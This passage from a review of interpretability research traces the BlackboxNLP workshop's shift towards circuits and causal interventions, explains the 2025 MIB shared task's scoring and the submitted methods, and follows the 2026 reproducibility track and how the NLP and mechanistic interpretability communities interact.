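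New contributors played a part at the start of this move. Nanda, Conmy and Rager had no papers in the 2021 or 2022 volumes, but between them they co-wrote five of the 35 papers in 2024. But none of them has a paper in the 2025 volume, where the share of intervention titles more than doubled.

By then, the workshop's regular authors were also using these methods, which the newcomers may have introduced. Michael Hanna's 2021 paper used prompts to test BERT's knowledge of noun categories. In 2023 Hanna helped identify the components responsible for gender bias in a language model, and in 2025 was first author of the Circuit-Tracer paper. Arnold's paper on steering came two years after a 2023 paper on the linguistic knowledge of BERT models trained to protect privacy.

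Some of the change could also be due to fashion in terminology. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how "mechanistic" came to cover almost any study of a model's internals, and why NLP researchers began to apply it to their own work. If they were only relabelling the same research, the table would exaggerate the move. But only three of the 14 titles were counted solely because of a word beginning with "mechanis-". Without them, the counts are four in 2024 and seven in 2025, still well above any earlier year.

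The organisers may also have encouraged the move towards causal interventions and circuits by inviting speakers and listing topics before most of the archival papers appeared. It is impossible to tell whether they influenced their colleagues or simply noticed early what those colleagues were starting to do.

### Little evidence from the I&A track

The I&A track may have moved in the same direction, but this is much less certain. The ACL Anthology does not sort conference papers by track, so a title count like the one for BlackboxNLP would also require each year's conference programme. The indirect evidence is limited and mixed.

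The track's keyword list of April 2024 still included probing but not circuits. But keyword lists lag behind research, and this one predates the 2024 workshop, where intervention titles first outnumbered probing titles. The theme of ACL 2026 included the question about "knobs" inside a model, but papers on the theme were separate from the regular track.

The 2023 BlackboxNLP programme included 24 Findings papers, a small sample of what the main conference was reviewing. Three mention probing in their titles and one mentions editing facts. The workshop's own archival papers from that year are similar, but the 24 may have come from any EMNLP track, and they predate the change in the workshop's paper titles.

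## The shared task on circuits and the reproducibility track

By 2025, researchers had several automatic methods for finding circuits, including attribution patching. They usually tested a new method on models, tasks and measures of success they had chosen themselves, so its advantage over older methods might not hold in other tests. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a fixed set of models, prompts and scores for comparing methods.

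BlackboxNLP's organisers built a shared task on this benchmark, seven years after the workshop's founders called for shared tasks. They published the call, *Shared Task*, on 14 May 2025, and teams had until 1 August to submit results. Teams could develop their methods on public data, but the final scores came from a private test set. Each team could submit to the public leaderboard only twice a week, which made it harder to tune a method to the private data by trial and error.

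### Models and tasks

MIB uses four open models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The test sizes below come from the organisers' report on the results, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | Example | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (names) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (Mary) | 1,000 |
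| Arithmetic | The sum of 13 and 25 | 1,000 each for addition and subtraction |
| Multiple choice | The colour of a box that the prompt has just described as brown | 50 |
| School science (ARC) | Multiple-choice questions that require knowledge | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |
| City attributes (RAVEL) | "Paris is on the continent of" (Europe) | 1,000 |

Mueller and colleagues chose the names and arithmetic tasks because many researchers had already studied them, and the two multiple-choice tasks because few had. The city task is used only in the causal-variable track.

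The organisers concentrated on combinations of model and task in which the model was right at least 75% of the time, since there is little point in looking for the circuit behind a task that a model can't do. GPT-2 Small completes 92% of the name sentences correctly but gets only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions right, so participants didn't have to find a circuit for those.

### Scoring a circuit

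In the circuit localisation track, teams had to find the connections (edges) that a model needs for a task. They could submit either a score for every edge or nine circuits, which contained at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges.

To test a circuit, the organisers run the model on a prompt but give every edge outside the circuit the value it would have on a counterfactual prompt. For the apple sentence, the counterfactual might have Mary giving the apple, so that the right answer is "John". Let m be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The faithfulness of a circuit C is

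f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual value. A circuit that does no better than the empty one has a faithfulness of 0, and one that prefers "Mary" exactly as strongly as the full model has a faithfulness of 1. The formula has the same form as the recovery measure for activation patching, but it applies to a whole circuit instead of one component.

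Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some components work against the right answer and a circuit may leave them out. Researchers had disagreed about whether that is good. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, both of which combine circuits of all sizes. If k is the share of edges in the circuit C_k, then

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the full model, so 0 is best.

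The following numbers are invented, and the example has only four circuit sizes.

| Edges kept | m | f | Distance of f from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (empty circuit) | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% (full model) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule connects neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas below them:

CPR = 0.1 × (0 + 0.75)/2 + 0.4 × (0.75 + 1.25)/2 + 0.5 × (1.25 + 1)/2 = 1.0

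CMD = 0.1 × (1 + 0.25)/2 + 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.25)/2 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.225

A perfectly faithful series of circuits would also have a CPR of 1.0. Here the small circuit falls short and the large one overshoots, and the two errors cancel out in CPR but not in CMD.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, and circuits small enough for a person to study have little influence. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, with no measurements in between, and only a tenth lies below 10%. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include more than half of the edges, the straight line from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100% still gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which are the scores of randomly chosen circuits for GPT-2 on the name task.

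The two scores also use different circuits. For CPR, MIB's code ranks edges by their signed scores, so it picks those that help the model most. For CMD, it ignores the sign and picks those with the strongest effect in either direction. A method can therefore have a CPR above 2 and a CMD near 0 on the same task, which would be impossible if both scores came from the same circuits.

### Scoring a causal variable

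The second track, causal variable localisation, starts with a hypothesis about the steps in a model's computation. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model computes whether to carry a 1. Teams have to find where the model stores this carry variable.

They submit a "featuriser" F, a function that rewrites an internal state h as a list of features, together with the reverse function F⁻¹. They also specify which features are supposed to hold the variable. The test swaps those features between two prompts. Mueller and colleagues use 17 + 25, where the units add up to 12 and the model should carry 1, and 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry:

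1. Run both prompts and apply F to the internal state of each.
2. Replace the chosen features of 17 + 25 with those of 30 + 47.
3. Convert the result back with F⁻¹ and let the model finish its computation.
4. Check whether the answer is 32, which is what 17 + 25 gives if one forgets to carry the 1.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. The test is demanding because changing the answer from 42 to any number other than the predicted one counts as a failure.

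The strongest baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the internal state from examples of the target variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw values in the state, which was disappointing for a method that was becoming popular at the workshop. No baseline found convincing evidence of a carry variable. DAS reached 54% on Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, and scores for Gemma-2 were at chance. The models may store the variable in a form that the baselines can't detect, or they may add numbers in some other way.

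### Three approaches to better circuits

The baseline to beat in the circuit track was EAP-IG-inputs, a refinement of attribution patching. It combines gradients computed at several points between the two prompts, five in MIB's tests, rather than relying on a single gradient. It outperformed exact patching in some cases, perhaps because exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples.

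All three groups tested the same three combinations of model and task. Each cell shows CPR and then CMD on the private test set.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
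| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Isolating path effects | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the three ensembles on the guess that different methods make different mistakes. The parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from three versions of attribution patching. The sequential ensemble starts edge pruning from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Edge pruning is a slower method that learns through training which edges the model doesn't need. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

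The hybrid raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, the best result on the leaderboard, but about three quarters of that gain came from GPT-2. The average CMD stayed at 0.03. The parallel ensemble had no average gain in CPR because a loss on multiple choice cancelled out its gains on names.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the scores from EAP-IG and changed how they turn them into a circuit. They noticed that some edges seemed to help the model on one sample of the data and harm it on another. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 on names and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice. They made three changes:

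- **Bootstrapping.** They score the edges on ten random resamples of the training data and drop edges whose sign is uncertain.
- **A minimum share of helpful edges.** With a ratio of 0.6 and a limit of 100 edges, for example, they first take the 60 most helpful edges and then the 40 strongest of the rest, whether helpful or harmful.
- **Integer linear programming.** The usual algorithm works backwards from the output and takes the best edge at each step. They instead search for the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

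In their bootstrapping filter, Nikankin and colleagues divide the standard deviation across resamples by the square root of the number of resamples, but in a bootstrap that standard deviation is already the standard error. With ten resamples, this makes the confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be, so the filter probably keeps some edges whose sign is uncertain.

In their own comparison on the public test set, they improved CPR and CMD in four of six cases each. The largest gain in CPR was 11%, for Qwen-2.5 on names. Integer linear programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. The weak point is therefore probably the edge scores themselves, which a better way of choosing edges can't do much to fix. The search also becomes too slow for larger models.

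Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths from the input to the output. When researchers patch a single edge, the change spreads through every later connection, so the edge's score includes the effects of many other routes. Isolating path effects (IPE) passes the change along one route only. For a path through components a, b and c, it computes

Δ_a = −f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

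Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

where x is a component's normal input and f is the function it computes. The first line removes the output of a, and the next two lines work out how that removal changes b and then c. Adding Δ_c to the model's final state shows what the model would predict without this path. A second version puts in values from a counterfactual prompt instead of removing the output.

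Because a model has far too many paths to test them all, Brunello and colleagues start at the output, extend paths backwards and abandon any whose effect falls below a threshold. Earlier researchers had worked out GPT-2's circuit for the name task by hand, and Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of its components but only 47.6% of its edges.

The counterfactual version had a CPR of 2.24 on GPT-2, well above the baseline, but on Qwen-2.5 it did little better than random circuits, whose CPR was 0.28 on names and 0.27 on multiple choice. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges, since Qwen-2.5 has more layers and therefore many more possible paths. The benchmark's format also suits the method poorly, because MIB accepts scores for edges but not for paths. They had to sum the scores of all the paths that share an edge, which loses the information that IPE is designed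 to find.

### Non-linear featurisers for causal variables

Only one team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal variable track. Arad and colleagues describe two ways the team extended DAS. The "orthogonal" featuriser passes the features through a simple curved function (tanh) during training. The "non-linear" featuriser also adds a small neural network, which lets it combine features in more complicated ways.

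The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers.

| Model and variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, continent of a city | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1, carrying a 1 | 54 | 53 | |
| Qwen-2.5, position of the right choice | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5, letter of the right choice | 86 | 90 | 89 |

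Gains of 8 to 12 points on cities are the clearest improvement in the shared task, but they may be weaker evidence about Llama-3.1 than they appear. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible featuriser can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. In that case the featuriser computes the variable itself, much as a probe can learn its task from an untrained network. Arad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask for more controls.

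The simpler featuriser did about as well as the more flexible one. This is mildly reassuring, because extra flexibility should help a featuriser that creates the variable rather than finding it. Neither entry helped with the carry variable, which was the hardest problem.

### The baseline varied more than the methods did

Arad and colleagues concluded that the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines, with no clear winner. But the size of the improvements depends on which baseline scores they are measured against. For EAP-IG-inputs, their table gives CPRs of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 on the three shared combinations. Mondorf and colleagues list those as public test set results and give the private test set results as 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15. Compared with the private results, better edge selection has no advantage on any of the three combinations.

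The differences between research groups are larger. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 2.49 for their EAP-IG baseline on GPT-2's public name test, while MIB reports 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. That gap of 0.64 is larger than the biggest gain over the baseline in the table of circuit results, the hybrid ensemble's 0.54. Mondorf and colleagues also could not exactly reproduce the public baselines. None of the reports gives margins of error for these scores, and the multiple-choice test has only 50 questions. On that test, the baseline's CMD is 0.08 for the public questions and 0.05 for the private ones, a larger difference than the hybrid ensemble's improvement of 0.01.

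A method that scores well has not necessarily found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues checked this with a model they had trained to use a known circuit. They scored each method's ranking of the edges by its AUC, where 1 is perfect. EAP-IG-inputs had an AUC of 0.71. A simpler version of attribution patching, which replaces values with averages, had 0.78, although its CMD for GPT-2 on names was far worse (0.29 against 0.03). Exact patching had 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Arad and colleagues report no such results for the submitted methods.

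Participation was low. Arad and colleagues count four teams and ten methods, but eight of the nine members of the team behind the causal variable entries were also on Mondorf's team, so there were effectively three groups. One of them included two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov. The private test set limits any advantage this gave them, but they had helped create the benchmark and knew it unusually well.

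Two of the three groups tested their circuit methods only on GPT-2 Small and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. Nikankin and colleagues also submitted circuits for the larger models, with mixed results. On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. The name task has been a standard example since researchers published its circuit in GPT-2, so methods may be well adapted to it. The private test set uses new names and objects but the same kind of problem. The organisers didn't compare running times, so it is unclear whether the hybrid ensemble's gains justify running four methods instead of one.

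### Explanations of random networks

In 2026 the BlackboxNLP organisers added a special track on reproducibility and reliability, which they also advertised as a Reproducibility Challenge. They justify the track with evidence that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of randomly initialised networks, which have no learned mechanism to explain.

The call for the challenge cites *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The scanner measured many places, and the neuroscientists deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, so some places passed by chance.

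Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and looked for patterns in its internal states that matched whether a review was positive. Several patterns passed the usual test for statistical significance, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the first result. The probe is a harder case because random weights still preserve some information about the words in a sentence, as the workshop's participants had known since its first year. Méloux and colleagues cite comparable results for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and the kind of causal analysis used in MIB's second track. A problem that many researchers associate with probes can therefore also affect interventions.

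Their first remedy is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe is right 85% of the time on the trained network, where guessing would give 50%. On 19 random copies it averages 75% and never exceeds 80%. The trained network scores highest of the 20, which would happen one time in 20 if training made no difference, so the p-value is 0.05. But training accounts for only 10 of the 35 percentage points by which the probe beats guessing. Méloux and colleagues report that their own test of this kind removed some false discoveries from probing and made the remaining effects considerably smaller.

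MIB's random baseline compares a method's circuit with randomly chosen edges in the same trained model. This tests whether the method chooses edges better than chance, but not whether it would also find a convincing circuit in an untrained model.

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a low bar. A large network may have several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. For example, two quite different circuits could both make GPT-2 answer "Mary", and a high faithfulness score for one would not rule out the other. The comparison with random networks can't help researchers choose between them. They would need more targeted interventions, in situations where the two circuits would produce different answers. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that there is always one true explanation, and would judge explanations by how well they let people predict and control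 a model.

### What the 2026 track asks for

The call invites authors to repeat an established result and add what the original study lacked. It particularly encourages three kinds of check:

- Random baselines, which show how much of a result would appear without any learned mechanism.
- Effect sizes, since a result can be statistically significant and still too small to matter.
- New models and datasets, because some well-known findings about BERT and GPT-2 may not hold elsewhere.

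The page for the BlackboxNLP challenge suggests further projects. Authors can put more effort into tuning the methods that a paper claims to beat, remove parts of a new method one at a time to see which produces the gain, or ask people whether an explanation is useful in practice. The shared task would be a good subject for the tuning project, given how much its baseline varied.

The organisers gave this work its own track because, they write, such studies "often lack an appropriate venue, as their scope tends to be quite narrow". A paper that repeats someone else's experiment on two more models offers no new method, so reviewers at a large conference may consider it too small a contribution. The track had its own submission site and double-blind review, and its deadline at the end of July was about two weeks later than the one for ordinary direct submissions. The organisers explicitly welcomed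 negative results, but presented the challenge as a way to enrich earlier work rather than to question its validity. This is a friendly way to invite criticism from a small field, though a failed replication does cast doubt on the original result.

BlackboxNLP had already published some work of this kind without a dedicated track. In the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, Xie and colleagues re-examined a method that changes selected neurons to make a model answer in the right language. They tested it on models trained to follow instructions, using prompts that named the desired language. On average, it reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83%, and the effect varied between models and tasks.

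The organisers' announcements predate the October 2026 workshop, so they give the track's rules but not its results. The track's value will depend partly on which findings people choose to repeat. If authors pick findings they already distrust, they will report many failures, and a high failure rate would be weak evidence about interpretability research as a whole.

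## How researchers from the two communities meet at these venues

BlackboxNLP's organisers describe the workshop as "an interdisciplinary meetup that allows for cross-collaboration". On the website for BlackboxNLP (2025), they list the same source disciplines as the founders did. They do not mention AI safety, which drew many mechanistic interpretability researchers to the subject, but since 2022 they have tried several times to reach that community too.

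### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The most detailed account of the two communities is the history by Saphra and Wiegreffe, which appeared at BlackboxNLP itself in 2024. Both had helped organise the workshop two years earlier, so they write from the NLP side, although they discussed the paper with Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and others from the mechanistic community. They distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic":

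- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a model that lead from input to output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research at all.

A linguist's probing study of BERT, for example, is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one.

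Even experts have trouble applying the word "mechanistic" consistently. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper that used it to edit facts in a language model, but he did not class that paper as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had already applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020. One group, led by Atticus Geiger, published its work at BlackboxNLP.

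Because the methods overlapped so much, some NLP researchers felt that newcomers were presenting old ideas as new. In 2023 Belinkov complained that one paper omitted about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe take most of this evidence from social media posts, which show that some prominent researchers were annoyed but not how common the feeling was.

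The newcomers had their own reasons for avoiding academic venues. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all, because the results might help others build dangerous AI. Many newcomers also entered the field through separate channels, such as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains people for AI safety research.

Saphra and Wiegreffe give partly practical reasons why NLP researchers nevertheless began to call their own work mechanistic. Charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, had given millions of dollars for such research. Professors needed to recruit students, and applicants to doctoral programmes were excited about the subject. By using the label, researchers could also show the mechanistic community that they wanted to take part in its discussions.

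Kowalska and Kwaśnicka dispute how far the label "mechanistic interpretability" has spread, writing that academics have not broadly adopted it. They searched Web of Science for the term together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Their search missed blogs, forums, and papers that use the methods without the name.

The BlackboxNLP proceedings contain less relabelling than Saphra and Wiegreffe's account suggests. Their abstract is the only one of the 35 in the 2024 volume that contains the word "mechanistic", even though the volume also includes papers by Nanda. Only two of the 63 full papers from 2024 and 2025 have the word in their titles, and one of those is Saphra and Wiegreffe's. Researchers may use the label more often in grant applications and on social media.

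Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by the background of its lead authors, since neither methods nor labels separate the communities well. A researcher could belong to both, for example by training at MATS and then publishing at ACL. Proceedings also do not include the career information needed to apply the rule, so any count based on it is approximate.

### Invited speakers and panels

BlackboxNLP's organisers invited Catherine Olsson of Anthropic to speak in 2022. In 2023 they held a panel on mechanistic interpretability and invited members of that community to take part. The panel discussed the division between the two communities.

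Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, conceded there that mechanistic researchers had started to publish at general machine learning conferences but had largely stayed away from the NLP venues that specialise in the same questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe make the same point. ACL's restrictions on preprints, which it lifted in 2024, had been one deterrent, particularly for people used to sharing results online immediately. Nanda was an exception, having co-written the Othello paper presented at the same workshop.

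In 2023, Belinkov also used social media to ask mechanistic researchers to submit their work to BlackboxNLP and the interpretability tracks, even if they disagreed with other approaches. He argued that meeting at the same conferences would help the community grow.

The 2025 programme had less of this outreach. The two invited speakers at BlackboxNLP were Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Verna Dankers of McGill University. Zhang's announced topic was whether interpretability could help deep learning overcome the limits of scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. The organisers used the panel slot for a roundtable on the shared task, which gave people working on circuits a common subject.

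Olsson and Nanda are therefore the only documented guests from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The record is incomplete because the ACL Anthology's 2024 entry lists papers but no speakers, and the BlackboxNLP organisers had not yet chosen or announced their 2026 speakers when they published the call in March. Invitations also show only whom the organisers wanted to reach, so papers are needed to establish whether those people later returned with their own work.

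The I&A track offers fewer chances to meet than the workshop. It has no speakers or panels of its own, and its authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Some academics with links to the mechanistic community have published at ACL, including Aryaman Arora, whose 2024 benchmark tests causal methods on linguistic tasks. But the proceedings do not list each paper's track, so it is hard to tell how many such papers the I&A chairs handled.

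### Papers from the mechanistic community

Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that mechanistic researchers avoided NLP venues was already out of date when it appeared. At least five other papers in the same volume came from that community, or 14% of the total. Nanda, Arthur Conmy or Can Rager co-wrote each of them:

| Subject | Authors |
|---|---|
| How models represent sentiment | Tigges, Hollinsworth, Geiger, Nanda |
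| Heads that erase earlier information | Janiak, Rager, Dao, Lau |
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and nine colleagues, including Conmy and Nanda |
| Copy suppression | McDougall, Conmy, Rushing, McGrath, Nanda |
| Attribution patching | Syed, Rager, Conmy |

Saphra and Wiegreffe presumably finished writing before they knew what else the workshop would publish. The sentiment paper had already been public since 2023 when the workshop published it.

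These papers put both communities in one volume, but there is little sign that the two write together. The five papers have 21 authors, and only Geiger co-wrote any of the other 30 papers, a study of recurrent networks with Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning. But this is weak evidence of separation, because only seven of the volume's roughly 125 authors have more than one paper in it.

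None of the 21 has a paper in the 2025 volume, but this could easily be chance rather than withdrawal. Only four of the other 104 or so authors from 2024 wrote a full paper for the 2025 volume, and at that rate about one of the 21 would return. The workshop's move from Miami to Suzhou may also have mattered.

### Joint papers and abstracts

The clearest joint paper is Circuit-Tracer (2025), which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote with Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic. Hanna had published at BlackboxNLP since 2021 and reviewed for it in 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule classifies papers by their lead authors, so it would probably place this one in NLP interpretability, even though half its authors are from Anthropic. Such a rule can hide the collaborations most relevant to how the two communities meet.

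Other cases are harder to classify. Nathalie Kirch and colleagues studied which features of a prompt make a model ignore its safety training. Their team included Helen Yannakoudakis, an established NLP researcher, and Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety. The benchmark behind the 2025 shared task was a larger joint project with 23 authors. Five of them have organised BlackboxNLP, and another, Geiger, helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024.

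Joint papers are good evidence that people from the two communities work together, but weaker evidence that a workshop introduced them, because co-authors must know each other before they submit. Hanna could have met the Anthropic researchers through BlackboxNLP, their published work, a research visit or another conference.

Submitting a non-archival abstract should be the easiest way for outsiders to take part, and the call for BlackboxNLP (2026) again accepts published work in this category. Several of the 26 abstracts in the 2025 programme cover subjects familiar from AI safety. Three titles mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one mentions misalignment. The programme lists these titles without authors, so we cannot tell from it which community each abstract came from.

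The BlackboxNLP abstract "Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains" was also a poster at a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025. Its authors presented the work to both fields within four months. One of them, Chris Callison-Burch, has worked in NLP for many years, so the abstract is better evidence of work moving between venues than of newcomers joining an NLP one. No other abstract from that year's BlackboxNLP has the same title as an ICML poster, though comparing titles would miss any work that was renamed.

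### The rival workshops

Mechanistic researchers could also meet at their own workshops. In 2024 Fazl Barez, Mor Geva, Lawrence Chan, Geiger, Kayo Yin, Nanda and Max Tegmark organised a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it as an example of how the mechanistic community prefers machine learning conferences and new workshops to ACL venues.

The organisers, however, came from both communities. Geva and Yin came from NLP, and Geiger had published at BlackboxNLP four years earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic interpretability meetings often have established NLP interpretability researchers as invited speakers. A rival workshop can therefore bring the two communities together even if it takes papers away from BlackboxNLP.

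The 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, which looked for practical uses of the research, is an even better example of the two communities meeting. Its programme lists 89 posters, while BlackboxNLP accepted 57 submissions of all kinds that year. The ICML workshop covered a wider area, including image models and medical data, so the difference does not measure the size of the mechanistic community. Been Kim, Sarah Schwettmann, Byron Wallace and Eric Wong gave the four invited talks. Saphra joined a panel with Barez, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Kyle Lo of the Allen Institute for AI.

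Nine of the 24 people who have ever organised BlackboxNLP appear on the ICML programme:

- Mueller, Wiegreffe, Arad, Tutek and Belinkov were among the authors of the poster on the shared task's benchmark.
- Alishahi, Chrupała and Mohebbi were among the authors of a poster on separating text from sound in speech models.
- Saphra was on the panel.

Two of BlackboxNLP's three founders presented work at the 2025 ICML workshop. Nanda co-wrote three posters there and Rager one, and neither had a paper at BlackboxNLP that year. The five mechanistic papers from 2024 had 21 authors, five of whom had a poster at the ICML workshop, compared with five of the roughly 104 other authors from that volume. The mechanistic authors were evidently still willing to present at workshops.

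Publication rules may explain some of this preference. Workshops at machine learning conferences usually have no archival proceedings, so researchers can publish the same paper at a main conference later. They lose that option if they publish an archival paper at BlackboxNLP, and a two-page abstract leaves little room to explain a circuit.

The organisers of the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to nine. Their deadline was 22 August, a week after BlackboxNLP's deadline for direct submissions, so the two workshops were competing for papers at almost the same time. BlackboxNLP's rule on withdrawing accepted archival papers from other venues also made it awkward to present the same work in full at both.

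The mechanistic workshops continued at ICML in 2026, and the number of venues is still growing. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals, including "Interpretability as a Science", planned for December in Sydney. Its aim, given in the subtitle as "rigorous foundations for understanding LLMs", is close to that of BlackboxNLP's new reproducibility track. Because NeurIPS rejects most proposals, no interpretability workshop is guaranteed a place there every year. BlackboxNLP is a more dependable venue for researchers to return to, having met every year since 2018.

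### Joined communities or borrowed methods

There is a good case that BlackboxNLP helped join the communities by inviting mechanistic researchers to take part, as well as borrowing their methods. Its organisers invited Olsson before most mechanistic researchers took much interest in academic venues, and discussed the division openly with Nanda a year later. The workshop published at least five mechanistic papers in 2024, and in 2025 it gave a talk slot to a paper by authors from both sides. Its shared task also gave both communities a common set of models and scores.

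The opposing case is that mechanistic research changed NLP researchers' work without bringing many mechanistic researchers into the workshop. Papers on interventions and circuits became more common there in 2025 even without Nanda, Conmy and Rager, since NLP researchers such as Hanna were also using these methods. No BlackboxNLP organiser has listed Anthropic or OpenAI as an affiliation, while many have presented work at machine learning workshops. More of the visible movement is from NLP towards machine learning than in the other direction.

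The second case fits the evidence somewhat better, at least for methods. Vocabulary changed less, judging by how rarely authors used "mechanistic" in titles and abstracts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka are more optimistic and write that the early clash led to productive dialogue, in which both communities reconsidered and combined their methods. They offer no measurements of this, and their account of the division draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe.

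Existing citation and co-authorship data cannot answer the question. *From Insights to Actions* uses citations to study a different question, how much interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. The author counts above cover too few people and years to show a trend, and they do not separate the workshop's effect from the field's general growth.

A larger study could classify researchers by where they published before 2022 and follow their later co-authors. Suppose a share p of the authors came from the mechanistic community. If people chose partners at random, the expected share of mixed papers among those with two authors would be

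2p(1 − p)

With p at 20%, this gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If only 5% of the papers were mixed, the communities would still be largely separate. A rise from 5% towards 32% over several years would suggest that they were merging. A growing number of circuit papers by NLP researchers alone would be consistent with those researchers borrowing methods. Newcomers since 2022 would need a separate category, because many may never have clearly belonged to either community.

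One could use citations to test the complaint that mechanistic researchers ignored earlier work. If contact between the communities helped, these researchers' newer papers should cite more of the relevant pre-2021 ACL literature than their older papers on similar subjects did. Crediting BlackboxNLP in particular would also require comparing attendees with similar researchers who did not attend, and checking whether the change came after the attendees went.

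## What the rest of NLP takes from interpretability and analysis papers

Critics often complain that interpretability research rarely helps anyone build a better model. Marius Mosbach, Vagrant Gautam and three colleagues examined this complaint in *From Insights to Actions* (EMNLP 2024) by studying how often NLP researchers cite interpretability and analysis papers, how they use them and how much they value them. The citation data start from conference papers published between 2018 and 2023, so they cover little of the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders that became common later.

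### Building the citation graph

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers from ACL and EMNLP. They used Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, to collect the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. This produced a network of 185,384 papers connected by 786,376 citations.

They also needed to know each paper's track. For ACL and EMNLP papers, they got this from conference programmes and programme chairs, then grouped the tracks into 27 categories because the names had changed over the years. For all other papers, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of relevant papers it finds, was 0.61 out of 1. Some errors were unavoidable because many papers fit more than one track.

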